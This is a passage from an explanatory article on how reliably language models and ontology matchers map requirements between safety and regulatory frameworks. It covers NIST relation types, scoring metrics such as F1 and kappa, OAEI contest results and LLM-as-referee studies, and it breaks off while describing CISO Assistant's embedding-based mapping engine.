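# How reliable are language models at mapping requirements across safety and regulatory frameworks?

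## What a mapping between two frameworks claims, and how its accuracy is measured

A crosswalk is a table that pairs the requirements of one standard, law or guideline with those of another. Security teams, auditors and regulators use crosswalks to work out how much of a new rulebook an organization already satisfies because it follows an old one. Specialists used to write these tables by hand, but organizations increasingly use language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that can fill in a table from written instructions. To judge whether a crosswalk is reliable, a reader needs to know what each pairing claims and how to check whether it is wrong.

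A framework is a document made up of requirements, such as a law with its articles, an ISO standard with its clauses, or a security catalogue with its controls. A mapping is a statement that a requirement in one framework relates to a requirement in another.

### Why organizations need crosswalks

Most sizable organizations follow several frameworks at once, some by law and some by choice, and each framework has its own structure and vocabulary. For example, a company that already follows the Cybersecurity Framework (CSF), a list of security outcomes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), may want to adopt ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. Its staff then have to sort the new requirements into those they already meet, those they do not, and those that conflict with the company's other commitments.

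Without a crosswalk, someone comparing two frameworks copies both documents into a spreadsheet. For each outcome in one, they pick a promising section heading in the other and read every requirement beneath it. *National Online Informative References (OLIR) Program* (Keller, Quinn et al., 2024), a guide to NIST's public catalogue of mappings, describes this as laborious and error-prone. It also reports that different people doing the same comparison arrive at different associations, which matters when deciding which associations are correct.

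With a crosswalk, the company can start from the outcomes it already achieves and look up their counterparts. A missing row leads to some duplicate work, since staff collect evidence for something they have already done. A wrong row can do more harm, because staff stop looking at a requirement that nobody has met. Keller and colleagues caution that mappings can help show compliance but do not themselves demonstrate or certify it.

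### What a single row asserts

The fullest guidance on what a row in a mapping means is the NIST report *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) begin by complaining that many existing mappings do not characterize the relationship at all. In their example, someone has mapped a standard's Identity Governance control to AC-2, Account Management, in SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security and privacy controls. The row shows only that the two controls are related. The reader has to open both documents to find out whether they are equivalent, whether one is a component or a prerequisite of the other, or whether they merely overlap.

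NIST calls a table of such rows a concept crosswalk. It takes little effort to make, and it can point readers to further material, link documents that are only weakly connected, and give a working group a first draft to refine. But its rows mean only "related", so readers need a written statement of what the table is for, and mappers often leave that out.

A *supportive* mapping also records how one requirement helps to achieve another. The basic relation is "supports", or "is supported by" in the other direction, and the mapper can add one of three properties to it.

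- *Example of*: the first requirement is one way of achieving the second, but other ways exist.
- *Integral to*: the first requirement is a component of the second, so nobody can achieve the second without it.
- *Precedes*: the first requirement is a prerequisite. It has to come earlier, but it is not itself part of the second.

Other labels cover identical wording, equivalent meaning in different words, contradiction, and no relationship worth recording. Scarfone and colleagues illustrate the properties with two NIST engineering projects. A certificate authority, which signs digital certificates, is an *example of* a means of managing credentials, because its signature allows a credential to be verified and revoked. An identity governance tool is *integral to* account management, a relation that the bare row above did not specify. The same tool *precedes* the control of information flows,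 because that control depends on access permissions that the tool helps to maintain.

None of the three properties means that the supporting requirement is enough to achieve the supported one. "Supports" applies whether the first requirement achieves the second in whole or only in part, and a requirement that is "integral to" another is necessary for it but may be only a small part of it. An auditor can conclude that evidence for requirement A will also do for requirement B if the two are labelled "identical" or "equivalent", or if B is integral to A or a prerequisite of it, since nobody can then achieve A without B. If A is labelled only as supporting B, the auditor cannot tell from the label whether the evidence will do.

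The third style, which uses five relations based on set theory, fits that question better. The table below lists them, with a last column added to show what each relation implies for compliance, assuming the mapper compared what the two requirements demand.

| Relation of A to B | Definition in NIST IR 8477, in short | An organization that meets all of A ... |
|---|---|---|
| Subset of | B contains everything in A, and more | still has part of B to do |
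| Superset of | A contains everything in B, and more | also meets B |
| Equal | A and B are the same, though the wording may differ | also meets B |
| Intersects with (overlap) | Each contains something the other lacks | still has part of B to do |
| No relationship | The contents do not overlap | has made no progress on B |

Scarfone and colleagues recommend this style when most pairs are the same or one contains the other, as with two versions of one standard, and few pairs overlap only partly. Laws and standards from different authors rarely meet that condition. "Intersects with" is also the least informative of the positive labels. NIST offers a way to convert set relations into supportive ones automatically (for instance, "subset of" becomes "supports, integral to"), but not for overlaps, because the label doesn't show which parts are shared, so an expert has to re-examine those pairs.

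The Secure Controls Framework is a catalogue of controls that its publisher maps to many other frameworks. Its *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) maps GOVERN 1.0, the first element of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to several of those controls. It labels two of these mappings as functional overlaps with a strength of 8 and one as a functional subset with a strength of 10. NIST allows mappers to attach such a strength score but prescribes no method for arriving at it, and Keller and colleagues call the score subjective. A score of 8 suggests that the two requirements have much in common, but it doesn't identify what they don't share.

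### Wording, meaning and effect

Every set relation comes with a rationale, which specifies how the mapper compared the two requirements. In a *syntactic* comparison, the mapper compares the wording word for word, without interpreting it. In a *semantic* comparison, the mapper compares what the requirements mean. In a *functional* comparison, the mapper compares the results of carrying them out.

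Scarfone and colleagues show the difference with a pair from NIST's frameworks. PR.AC-1, in version 1.1 of the CSF, and PR.AC-P1, in the Privacy Framework, both call on an organization to issue, manage, verify, revoke and audit identities and credentials. PR.AC-1 applies this to authorized "devices, users and processes", and PR.AC-P1 to authorized "individuals, processes, and devices". Apart from the order of the list, the only difference is "users" versus "individuals".

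On a syntactic rationale, PR.AC-1 and PR.AC-P1 intersect because each contains a word that the other lacks. On a semantic rationale, they are equal if "users" in PR.AC-1 and "individuals" in PR.AC-P1 are the same people, but PR.AC-1 is a subset of PR.AC-P1 if users are only some of the individuals. NIST's published mapping lists the pair as equal on a semantic rationale. A functional comparison could still give a different result, for example if one organization's practice under PR.AC-1 left out visitors who have a badge but no account.

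The same pair of requirements therefore has more than one correct relation, and a relation is ambiguous without its rationale. NIST requires mappers to state both the relation and the rationale, and lets them map a pair several times using different rationales.

A harder case appears in NIST's *Control Mapping Model*, which documents a machine-readable format for mappings in NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). It compares two controls on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The first reads "Implement TLS" and the second reads "Implement TLS version 1.2 or above". On the syntactic rationale, NIST labels the first control a subset of the second, because the second requires more and an assessor needs more tests to check it. On the functional rationale, NIST labels the first a *superset*, because four versions of TLS satisfy it and only two satisfy the second.

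Both labels describe the same asymmetry, in which anyone who meets the second control also meets the first, but not the reverse. The functional label runs in the opposite direction from the table above because it is based on what each control permits, whereas the table is based on what each control demands. A compliance program with the simple rule "superset means that meeting A also meets B" would therefore pass a server running TLS 1.0 on a control that requires at least 1.2. NIST's own automatic conversion would also be wrong here, because it would make version 1.2 or above an integral part of implementing TLS, although version 1.0 satisfies the first control. This pair shows why Scarfone and colleagues advise anyone converting mappings to consider the context in which the mapper worked.

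### How "equal" can hide a gap

A false equivalence is a mapping that treats two requirements as interchangeable when meeting one does not meet the other.

- Requirement A: *The organization encrypts its backups and tests once a year that it can restore them.*
- Requirement B: *The organization encrypts its backups and keeps a copy at a second site.*

A and B both require encryption, but A also requires a restore test and B a second location, so the correct relation is overlap. Suppose a mapper records "equal" instead, and a company has good evidence that it meets A because its backups are encrypted and passed a restore test last year. It keeps every copy in the basement beneath its servers. When the company adopts the second framework, its compliance software applies the evidence for A to B and marks B as met. Nobody is prompted to check for a second location, and a flood could destroy every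 backup. If the mapper had recorded "overlap", the software could have marked B as partly met and assigned someone to check what else it requires.

The error also affects a company that starts from B, which won't learn about the restore test. It is hard to spot in the table because A and B do belong together, so a reviewer who checks only whether they are about the same thing will find no problem.

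Similar wording makes this kind of mistake easy for both people and software. Many mapping tools use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A tool can then measure how close two requirements are and propose every pair that scores above some threshold. The two backup requirements would probably score as close, and so would the two TLS controls. But the usual measures of closeness give the same value from A to B as from B to A, whereas "subset" has a direction. The score therefore doesn't show which of two requirements is stricter, or what either leaves out.

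### NIST on human judgment and on mappings by AI

Scarfone and colleagues treat mapping prose requirements as a task for people, because ordinary language needs human interpretation both when an expert makes the mapping and when somebody uses it. A software setting, by contrast, can have an exact form that machines can apply with no dispute over its meaning.

In their procedure, the expert first writes a use case that states who will use the mapping and why, which kinds of items it relates and at what level of detail, in which direction it runs, and how exhaustive it will be. One of their model use cases is a single sentence about security officers and assessors who need to know how far the requirements of standard A help to satisfy the recommendations of standard B. The expert then maps a representative sample and has other experts review it together with the use case, which exposes a badly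 chosen relation style early and limits the influence of one person's bias. The expert should record a reason for each relation. They also suggest examining pairs in the opposite direction even when the mapping will run only one way, because this sometimes reveals relations the expert missed.

That guidance dates from 2024 and does not cover mappings made by AI. NIST has since addressed them in several places. NIST's *Control Mapping Model v1.2.3 XML Format Reference* describes a field in the OSCAL mapping format that records whether a mapping was made by human, automation or hybrid methods. Other fields hold the rationale, the status (such as draft or complete) and a confidence score, which is the author's own estimate that the mapping is correct. A user can therefore tell whether a machine produced a row, if the mapper recorded the method honestly. NIST also says that the syntactic method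 is the best suited to automation. That is plausible and somewhat worrying, because compliance decisions usually depend on the functional relation.

NIST's *Informative References Quick-Start Guide* (2026), a draft from March, is more optimistic about AI tools. It says they can produce accurate crosswalks "based on validated NIST relationships", and suggests that official identifiers will help keep models from inventing mappings. The draft also says that NIST checks whether outside submissions to its catalogue follow its submission rules, but not whether they are correct. A model that takes its relations from the catalogue can therefore pass on errors that NIST has not checked for. The notice for the final version, NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, issued later that year, tied the use of AI to "continuous evaluation and improvement".

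The most direct statement is in another draft, NIST's *Quick-Start Guide for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) for CSF Analysis and Reporting* (August 2026). NIST expects AI to cut the time to produce a first draft of a security profile from weeks to hours. It also asks for review of AI-assisted mappings, especially where there is little explicit reference data. Each AI-assisted mapping should keep its identifiers, source context, provenance and status, so that nobody relies on an unsupported row without expert review. It should be labelled "proposed" or "derived" until an expert has validated it. The guide also recommends running several AI tools and comparing their results, and warns that output can change over time.

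This advice on handling AI-made mappings is sensible, and it keeps the 2024 position that a person has to decide. But it includes no figure for how often the mappings are wrong, so a reviewer who follows it cannot tell whether to expect one bad row in a hundred or one in three.

### Precision, recall and F1

Measuring the errors requires a reference mapping, which is a list of mappings that experts have made or approved. An evaluator compares the tool's proposals with that list and computes three figures.

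- Precision = correct proposed mappings ÷ all proposed mappings
- Recall = correct proposed mappings ÷ all mappings in the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference for two frameworks contains 50 mappings. A tool proposes 40, of which 30 are in the reference. Its precision is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and its recall is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 67%. Low precision means reviewers have to remove wrong mappings, or some get through. Low recall means correct mappings are missing, which is harder for reviewers to notice because they see only what the tool proposed.

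Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is of little use for this task. If each framework has 100 requirements and the reference contains only 50 of the 10,000 possible pairs, a tool that proposes no pairs is 99.5% accurate. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, gives a low score to a tool that proposes every pair. Such a tool has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5%, so its F1 is about 1%, while an ordinary average would be about 50%.

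These formulas don't define what counts as correct. If a proposal only has to name the right pair, the false equivalence between the two backup requirements counts as a success. Suppose the tool gave the right relation type for only 18 of the 30 correct pairs above. If the relation type must also be right, the tool's precision falls from 75% to 45% and its recall from 60% to 36%. A tool can therefore find pairs with high precision and still propose many false equivalences, so a published score means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used.

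The reference itself may be incomplete. Scarfone and colleagues advise mappers to record only the strongest direct relations, not every tenuous link. NIST warns users of its format to infer nothing from what a mapping leaves out, since nobody can tell how complete it is. Standard scoring nevertheless counts any proposal outside the reference as an error, although some of these proposals may be sound relations that the experts left out on purpose or overlooked. Measured precision can therefore understate a tool's real precision, and recall covers only the mappings that the experts listed.

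### Cohen's kappa

Because experts disagree about mappings, it is also useful to know how far two raters agree, whether they are two people, two models, or a person and a model. The raw percentage of agreement flatters them when one answer is much more common than the others, since two raters who both favour the common answer will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, which carries the name of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts that luck:

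κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two raters sort 100 requirements into a main category and one other. Each puts 85 in the main category, and they agree on 86 of the 100. Those totals fix the whole picture:

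| | Rater 2: main | Rater 2: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: main | 78 | 7 | 85 |
| Rater 1: other | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.86. Chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 for the main category plus 0.15 × 0.15 for the other, which makes 0.745. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.45. It is much lower than observed agreement because the raters often disagreed about which requirements fell outside the main category. Of the 15 that rater 1 placed outside it (bottom row), rater 2 agreed on only 8.

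Suppose rater 2 is replaced by a program that answers "main category" every time without reading the requirements. Scored against rater 1, it is right on 85 of 100 requirements. This 85% accuracy is one percentage point below rater 2's raw agreement with rater 1. Chance agreement is also 0.85 (0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0), so the program's kappa is 0.

Kappa depends on how evenly the categories are filled. If both raters had split the requirements 50 to 50 and again agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 0.5 and kappa 0.72. Two studies with the same raw agreement can therefore report different kappas, and a kappa is hard to interpret without the category totals. In its basic form, kappa also treats all disagreements alike, so confusing "equal" with "overlap" counts the same as confusing "equal" with "no relationship", although the consequences for an audit may differ a great deal.

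Agreement also doesn't guarantee correctness. Two models trained on much the same text may both wrongly treat the backup requirements as equivalent, and this shared mistake will raise their kappa. Comparing several AI tools, as NIST suggests, will show the rows on which they differ, but someone still has to check a sample of the rows on which they agree against the two source documents.

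## Two decades of ontology matching contests

Computer scientists have scored automatic mappings between ontologies against expert ones since 2004. An ontology is a vocabulary written in a formal language that software can process. It lists the classes of things in a domain, such as the parts of the body, arranges them from general to specific, and adds logical statements about them, called axioms (for example, that no artery is a vein). Different institutions often build ontologies of the same domain independently. Ontology matching is the task of finding which class in one corresponds to which class in another, which is similar to mapping requirements in a crosswalk.

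### Tasks, references and scores

The Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI) grew out of two events in 2004 and has held a campaign every year since. *Results of the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative 2025* (Abd Nikooie Pour, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2025) reports 20 systems on 12 tracks, whose subjects range from anatomy and disease to archaeology and product catalogues. In most tracks, the organizers publish the ontologies and developers submit their matching systems. The organizers then run the systems and score the output against a reference mapping by precision, recall and F1.

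Two of the contest's practices affect what its scores mean for compliance work. Most of the references are public, and developers may tune their systems on the public ones before submitting. Most tracks also test only for equality. In the anatomy track, the organizers delete every other relation from a system's output before scoring it.

### What string comparison finds in the anatomy task

Since 2007 the anatomy track has used the same two vocabularies, a mouse anatomy with 2,744 classes and a human anatomy with 3,304. They form about nine million possible pairs, and the reference mapping contains 1,516 of them. OAEI's *Anatomy* (2025) describes many of the 1,516 as "rather trivial" because simple string comparison finds them, while others take careful analysis and sometimes medical knowledge.

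The organizers run a baseline program to show how many of the correct pairs are trivial. It pairs two classes only if their labels are the same after minor normalization, such as ignoring capital letters. It proposes 946 pairs, with a precision of 0.997 and a recall of 0.622, which gives an F1 of 0.766 without any knowledge of anatomy. A matcher with an F1 of 0.88 is therefore only about 0.11 better than a program that compares spelling.

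The organizers deal with this by also reporting "recall+", which is recall over only those reference pairs whose normalized labels differ. The baseline found about 943 correct pairs, so some 573 remain for recall+, on which its score is zero by construction. These selected results come from the 2025 campaign:

| System | Use of language models | Precision | Recall | Recall+ | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
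| Matcha | as one part of its method | 0.951 | 0.931 | 0.820 | 0.941 |
| Agent-OM | throughout | 0.959 | 0.883 | 0.698 | 0.920 |
| LogMapLLM | for uncertain pairs only | 0.964 | 0.842 | 0.588 | 0.899 |
| LogMap-Bio | none | 0.885 | 0.911 | 0.766 | 0.898 |
| LogMap | none | 0.917 | 0.848 | 0.602 | 0.881 |
| String baseline | none | 0.997 | 0.622 | 0.000 | 0.766 |

Matcha, the best system, missed roughly 100 of the 573 harder pairs, and LogMap missed about 230. Matcha's F1 was 0.941 in both 2022 and 2024. Abd Nikooie Pour and colleagues describe a "performance plateau" across the tracks that match classes.

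### Weaker results outside anatomy

The conference track uses seven ontologies about organizing academic conferences and scores systems on all 21 pairings. Conferences are a far more familiar subject than anatomy, but the best F1 was only 0.65, from the system ALIN (precision 0.62, recall 0.68). A baseline that counts the letters in which two names differ reached 0.56. The scoring covers properties (relations such as "has author") as well as classes, and two of the seven systems did not match properties at all.

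In a smaller track on the circular economy, the reuse and recycling of materials, all four systems proposed false pairs because the two names had a word in common. LogMap came first with an F1 of 0.646, but half of the pairs it proposed were wrong. Every mapping that Matcha gave its highest confidence score was a false positive, so a compliance team that reviewed only the low-confidence rows of such an output would have missed those errors.

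The track closest to regulation is Beyond Equivalence, introduced in 2025. Systems must label a pair of classes as equal, overlapping, disjoint, or one containing the other. Half of the ten data sets pair industrial product classifications, such as eClass and the UN's product code UNSPSC. Like security frameworks, these classifications are standards written by separate bodies for overlapping purposes, and few of their categories match exactly (see the counts below).

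| Pair of classifications | Equal | One contains the other | Overlap | Best F1, exact relation required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETIM and eClass | 2,371 | 1,016 | 291 | 0.441 |
| eClass and GPC | 251 | 1,630 | 11,014 | 0.004 |
| GPC and UNSPSC | 255 | 1,627 | 17,738 | 0.006 |
| GPC and UNSPSC, extended | 381 | 4,599 | 23,600 | 0.004 |
| eClass and UNSPSC | 329 | 1,884 | 55,573 | 0.002 |

Where overlap dominates, every system scored below 0.01, mostly because matchers specialize in finding equal pairs. Even a system that found all 329 equal pairs between eClass and UNSPSC and proposed nothing else would have a recall of 329 ÷ 57,786, or 0.6%, and an F1 of about 0.01.

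The organizers therefore also computed a more lenient score. It replaces each mapping with the sets of narrower classes that fall under it and gives credit for the overlap between two sets, so a system that calls "telephones" and "mobile telephones" equal gets partial credit. Averaged over all ten data sets, LogMap came first of only three systems, counting its variants as one, with a precision of 0.22, a recall of 0.19 and an F1 of 0.20. The other two were Matcha and MDMapper. Liu, Hansen and Grode (2025) built MDMapper specifically for product data and for relations other than equality, as they describe in *MDMapper Results for OAEI 2025*. MDMapper led on the product classifications, with a lenient F1 of 0.13.

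Neither Agent-OM nor LogMapLLM entered Beyond Equivalence. The low scores therefore come from established matchers and don't show how well a current language model would identify the relation type. OAEI (2026) has kept the track for this year's campaign and added one on defence and intelligence ontologies. No track in either year uses laws or control catalogues.

### Systems with and without language models

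Language models had no clear lead in the 2025 campaign. Agent-OM is the entry that depends on them most, and *Agent-OM Results for OAEI 2025* (Qiang, Wang and Taylor, 2025) describes a production version that runs on commercial models. It came second in anatomy but fourth in the conference track, behind LogMap. On one set of cancer terms it scored 0.211, against 0.736 for LogMap. Matcha also uses language models, according to OAEI, but it combines them with several other matching methods, so its success in anatomy can't be credited to them alone.

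LogMap allows a fairer comparison because the same matcher competed in several versions. *LogMap Family welcomes LogMapLLM in the OAEI 2025* (Jiménez-Ruiz, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) reports results for the standard version, for LogMapLLM, which adds a language model, and for LogMap-Bio, which instead looks terms up in BioPortal, a large public repository of biomedical ontologies. On the five tasks of the Bio-ML track, which cover diseases, drugs and parts of the body, the average F1 was 0.718 for LogMap, 0.751 for LogMapLLM and 0.762 for LogMap-Bio. Among all participants, LogMap-Bio ranked first overall and LogMapLLM second.

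So the language model helped, but slightly less than expert-made vocabularies did. Most of LogMap-Bio's advantage came from one task, on genetic and rare diseases, where it scored 0.715 against 0.626 for LogMapLLM. The ranking calls for some caution because, according to OAEI's *Bio-ML Track* (2025), developers may submit result files directly and the organizers accept them on trust.

### A language model as referee for uncertain pairs

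*Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2026), the research behind LogMapLLM, measures the language model's errors separately from those of the matcher around it. An "oracle" here is any outside party, human or machine, that judges whether a proposed pair is right. The procedure has four steps.

1. LogMap compares names and structure, and decides the clear cases by itself.
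2. It sets aside the pairs about which its rules are uncertain. In the anatomy task there were 259 of these, of which 165 were correct and 94 wrong.
3. For each uncertain pair, a program fills in a prompt with the two names and their parent classes, and the model has to answer "True" or "False". If the answer is neither, the program asks again.
4. LogMap keeps or drops the pair accordingly and completes the mapping.

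In one example, about the lining of the lung's air sacs, the researchers ask the model whether "alveolus epithelium", which belongs to "lung epithelium", means the same thing as "Alveolar_Epithelium", which belongs to "Epithelium". They wrote six templates for such prompts, two that present the information as a structured list and four that use ordinary sentences. Some include a second level of parent classes, some include synonyms, and one includes both.

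The experiments tested GPT-4o Mini from OpenAI and four versions of Google's Gemini Flash on nine biomedical tasks, and several open-weight models on anatomy alone. They cost less than $50 in total. The best combination was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt that used ordinary sentences and included synonyms. Averaged over the nine tasks, it accepted 82% of the correct pairs (sensitivity) and rejected 73% of the wrong ones (specificity).

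That average combines widely different results. The model rejected 88% of the wrong pairs on the rare-disease task, but only 59% on the cancer terms. When matching an anatomy ontology to the clinical vocabulary SNOMED, it accepted fewer than half of the correct pairs. All of these tasks are biomedical and use the same prompt, so their error rates can't be applied to a pair of security standards.

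For compliance work, approving a wrong pair is more dangerous than rejecting a correct one, and most of the models were prone to it. In the anatomy task, Gemini 1.5 Flash accepted 99% of the correct pairs but rejected only 32% of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 41% of the wrong pairs, GPT-4o Mini 51% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%. All of these models are now old, and the Gemini models improved greatly with each version, so a current model would probably do better still.

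#### The effect on the final mapping

Across the nine tasks, LogMap's average F1 was 0.737 on its own and 0.749 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as referee. Precision rose from 0.811 to 0.851, while recall fell from 0.691 to 0.683. F1 fell on two of the tasks.

The gain is small because the model judges only the pairs that LogMap sends it, so it cannot recover a correct pair that LogMap never considered. The contest's interactive track simulates a human reviewer by answering from the reference mapping. Even when this reviewer makes no errors, LogMap's F1 in anatomy rises only from 0.880 to 0.912, and its recall stays at 0.846. The language model raised F1 to 0.898, a little over half of the possible gain.

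Lushnei and colleagues also compared the model with simulated reviewers who answer wrongly at a fixed rate. Overall, the model performed about as well as a reviewer who is wrong 20% of the time and significantly worse than one who is wrong 10% of the time. No human experts took part, and real experts do not make mistakes at random, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model is better or worse than a specialist.

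Whether a fallible reviewer helps also depends on which pairs they review. In the conference track, ALIN's F1 is 0.665 without a reviewer. A simulated reviewer with a 10% error rate raises it to 0.708, but one with a 20% error rate lowers it to 0.635. Most of the pairs ALIN sends for review are wrong, so even a careful reviewer has many chances to approve a bad one. At the 10% error rate, only 56% of the reviewer's approvals were correct.

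By the same arithmetic, a model with good error rates on a balanced test can still produce a bad crosswalk. About half of the pairs that LogMap referred to the model were correct. Suppose a compliance tool instead uses a model with Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rates to check 1,000 candidate pairs of requirements, of which 100 are correct. The model would accept 82 of the correct pairs and about 245 of the 900 wrong ones, so three quarters of the rows in the resulting table would be wrong. The real share could be much lower, because many of the 900 would be easier to reject than LogMap's uncertain pairs.

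### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

Lushnei and colleagues found almost no variation in the performance of Gemini 2.0 Flash over four runs of the same prompt, but rewording the prompt could change a model's performance a great deal. They measure performance by Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1), on which guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1. Qwen3-8b, a small open-weight model, scored 0.08 in anatomy with the basic structured prompt and 0.59 with the sentence prompt that included synonyms.

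*OLaLa* (Hertling and Paulheim, 2023), an earlier system, shows the same effect on a larger scale. It used an embedding model to pick the five nearest candidates for each anatomy class, about 22,000 pairs in total, and then asked a version of Meta's Llama 2 about each pair. Hertling and Paulheim tried ten prompts and kept the rest of the system fixed.

- A one-line question asking whether the two terms were the same gave an F1 of 0.454.
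- An instruction to "classify if the following two concepts are the same", with the terms under separate headings, gave 0.861.
- Six worked examples without any instruction gave 0.807.
- The same six examples after one sentence describing the task gave 0.902.

The last two prompts differ by a single sentence, which lowered precision from 0.979 to 0.914 and raised recall from 0.687 to 0.891. With the last prompt, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.725, while the version without chat training scored 0.901.

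Hertling and Paulheim compared the prompts against the anatomy track's reference, took their worked examples from the same track, and reported the winning prompt's score on it. They consider the effect of the examples negligible, which is reasonable for six pairs. Choosing the best of ten prompts on the test data is a more serious source of upward bias. With the same settings, OLaLa scored 0.510 on a pair of environmental ontologies, where LogMap scored 0.713. Llama 2 is three years old, and newer models may be less sensitive to phrasing. Even so, a vendor's accuracy figure applies to the prompt the vendor tested, and a team that rewrites the prompt should measure accuracy again.

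### Removing mappings that contradict each other

Because ontologies contain axioms, software can detect some wrong mappings without a reference set of correct ones. Suppose one conference ontology has the classes "accepted paper" and "rejected paper" and an axiom that nothing belongs to both. In a second ontology, "rejected paper" is a kind of "evaluated paper". If a matcher equates "evaluated paper" with "accepted paper" and also equates the two "rejected paper" classes, the mappings imply that every rejected paper is also an accepted paper, which conflicts with the axiom.

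Each mapping looks plausible alone, but together they imply that every rejected paper in the second ontology is an evaluated paper, hence an accepted paper, and also a rejected paper in the first ontology's sense. The axiom forbids this combination, so the class "rejected paper" can have no members. A reasoner, a program that derives the consequences of axioms, detects this when it merges the two ontologies. Logical repair then removes mappings until the contradiction disappears, typically starting with those to which the matcher assigned the lowest confidence. Here the right choice is to remove the first mapping.

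LogMap includes such a repair step. In the anatomy track, only four systems produced mappings free of contradictions, and all four were versions of LogMap. In the conference track, LogMap had no such violations, while ALIN had 107, Matcha 115 and Agent-OM 136. ALIN still had the best F1 there, so consistency and accuracy are separate qualities. LSMatch, a simpler system, also had no violations, but it found only 41% of the correct pairs. A set of mappings can be free of contradictions because it is small, or because the axioms don't constrain the classes it gets wrong.

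The organizers also count mappings that create a new relation between two classes of the same ontology. Several systems produced mappings that imply such a relation between "invited speaker" and "paper author". OAEI (2025) warns that some of these relations may be true and simply missing from the original ontology. A person therefore has to check them, whereas a contradiction proves that something is wrong.

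### Incomplete references and leaked answers

All these scores depend on imperfect references. The organizers call the oldest conference reference "not fully complete" and describe the knowledge graph reference as only partial. The anatomy reference came from specialists in mouse genetics, and a later researcher corrected several problems in the data.

A reference can depend heavily on who approves it. In one experiment on the conference track, researchers asked a group of people whether they agreed with each pair in the expert reference, and almost no one agreed with some of the pairs. When the organizers counted only pairs that at least half the group accepted, recall rose for all seven systems, by 0.04 to 0.21. The group could reject pairs but not add any, so the experiment could not reveal matches that the experts had missed.

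Public references create another problem for testing language models, because the answers may be in their training data. Lushnei and colleagues checked for this on a task that links two disease vocabularies. They gave the model the identifiers of two classes, without names or context, and asked whether the classes were equivalent. A model that had memorized the published list of identifier pairs should do well, but Youden's index was about 0.01, no better than guessing.

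The test makes it unlikely that the model was reproducing that list from memory, but it could still have learned the same pairs by name, for instance from medical web pages that give a disease's synonyms. Lushnei and colleagues say they cannot rule out exposure to the benchmarks and call for new tasks with hidden references.

### How far the results carry over to regulation

An F1 of 0.94 in anatomy is poor evidence that software can map one security standard to another almost as well, because that inference depends on several premises, most of them weak.

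Ontology matching relies on names carrying much of the meaning. In anatomy, matching identical labels finds 62% of the correct pairs. A requirement is usually a sentence or a paragraph, and its title may be no more than "risk assessment", which gives little indication of what an organization has to do. Language models have an advantage over string comparison because they can recognize that two different phrases describe the same activity. The circular economy results illustrate the opposite problem, where the same words refer to different things.

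Equality is also a poor model for most pairs of requirements. The prompts in the oracle study ask for "True" or "False", but the two backup requirements described earlier share encryption and differ in the rest. Answering "True" would wrongly treat them as equivalent, while answering "False" would delete a row showing that the company had already done part of the work. Product classifications are a better comparison than anatomy, and the scores there were very low. Those scores came mostly from systems that look for equality, but there is some evidence that language models also struggle to choose the relation. *LLM Driven Justified Ontology Alignment* (2026) found that they proposed good candidates, particularly where names were similar, but were still limited in distinguishing meanings and selecting the relation.

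Many matchers also assume that each class has at most one counterpart. OLaLa enforces this with a filter that keeps only the best-scoring combination of one-to-one pairs. The assumption is sound in anatomy, since a mouse and a human each have one kind of liver. But an article of a law may correspond to a dozen controls in a security catalogue, and the filter would keep only one of them.

Logical repair carries over only in part, because legal prose has few formal axioms. A typical standard doesn't specify that any two of its controls are mutually exclusive, so a reasoner has almost no rules to check a mapping against. A limited version is possible if experts first record how the requirements within one framework relate to each other. If a crosswalk lists a control as equivalent to both requirement X and requirement Y, but the experts have noted that X demands more than Y, software can flag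 that at least one of the two rows is wrong. This check would catch only errors that contradict the experts' notes.

Using a model as a second check on doubtful pairs transfers more easily to requirements, since it needs only two texts and a question. In the biomedical tasks, this check removed more bad pairs than good ones and raised precision at very low cost. To test whether it does the same for requirements, an evaluator would need a reference mapping that records relation types and includes enough wrong pairs to measure how often the model approves them.

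Leakage would be harder to exclude in such a test than in the contests. NIST publishes its crosswalks, and control numbers such as AC-2 appear in many public documents, often next to their counterparts in other standards. A model given only two control numbers might well answer correctly from memorized text. That is useful for looking up an established mapping, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a new law. A fair test would use a framework that appeared after the model's training, or an unpublished crosswalk.

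## Matching security controls by text similarity and by language model

Compliance software already produces crosswalks with some of the techniques from the matching contests. One well-documented example is CISO Assistant, an open-source tool by intuitem that security teams use to plan and record audits. It ships with more than 150 frameworks, and its *Use cases* promises "assess once, comply everywhere". According to intuitem's *Understand mapping*, a user who has audited against one framework can apply a mapping to carry the audit's content over to another. If the mapping wrongly marks two requirements as "equal", a good result can therefore carry over to a requirement the organization has not met.

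### The two engines in CISO Assistant

In *AI-Assisted mapping generation*, Smimite explains that the developers wanted to automate mapping because it takes experts too long. Two frameworks of 100 requirements each form 10,000 pairs, and at two to three minutes per pair an expert would need 300 to 500 hours. This estimate is probably high, because experts usually go to the most promising section instead of comparing every pair. But 100 frameworks can be paired in 4,950 ways, so mapping them all by hand is infeasible even if each pair of frameworks takes far less time.

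The faster engine relies on embeddings.

1. A program reads both frameworks and puts the headings above each requirement in front of its text.
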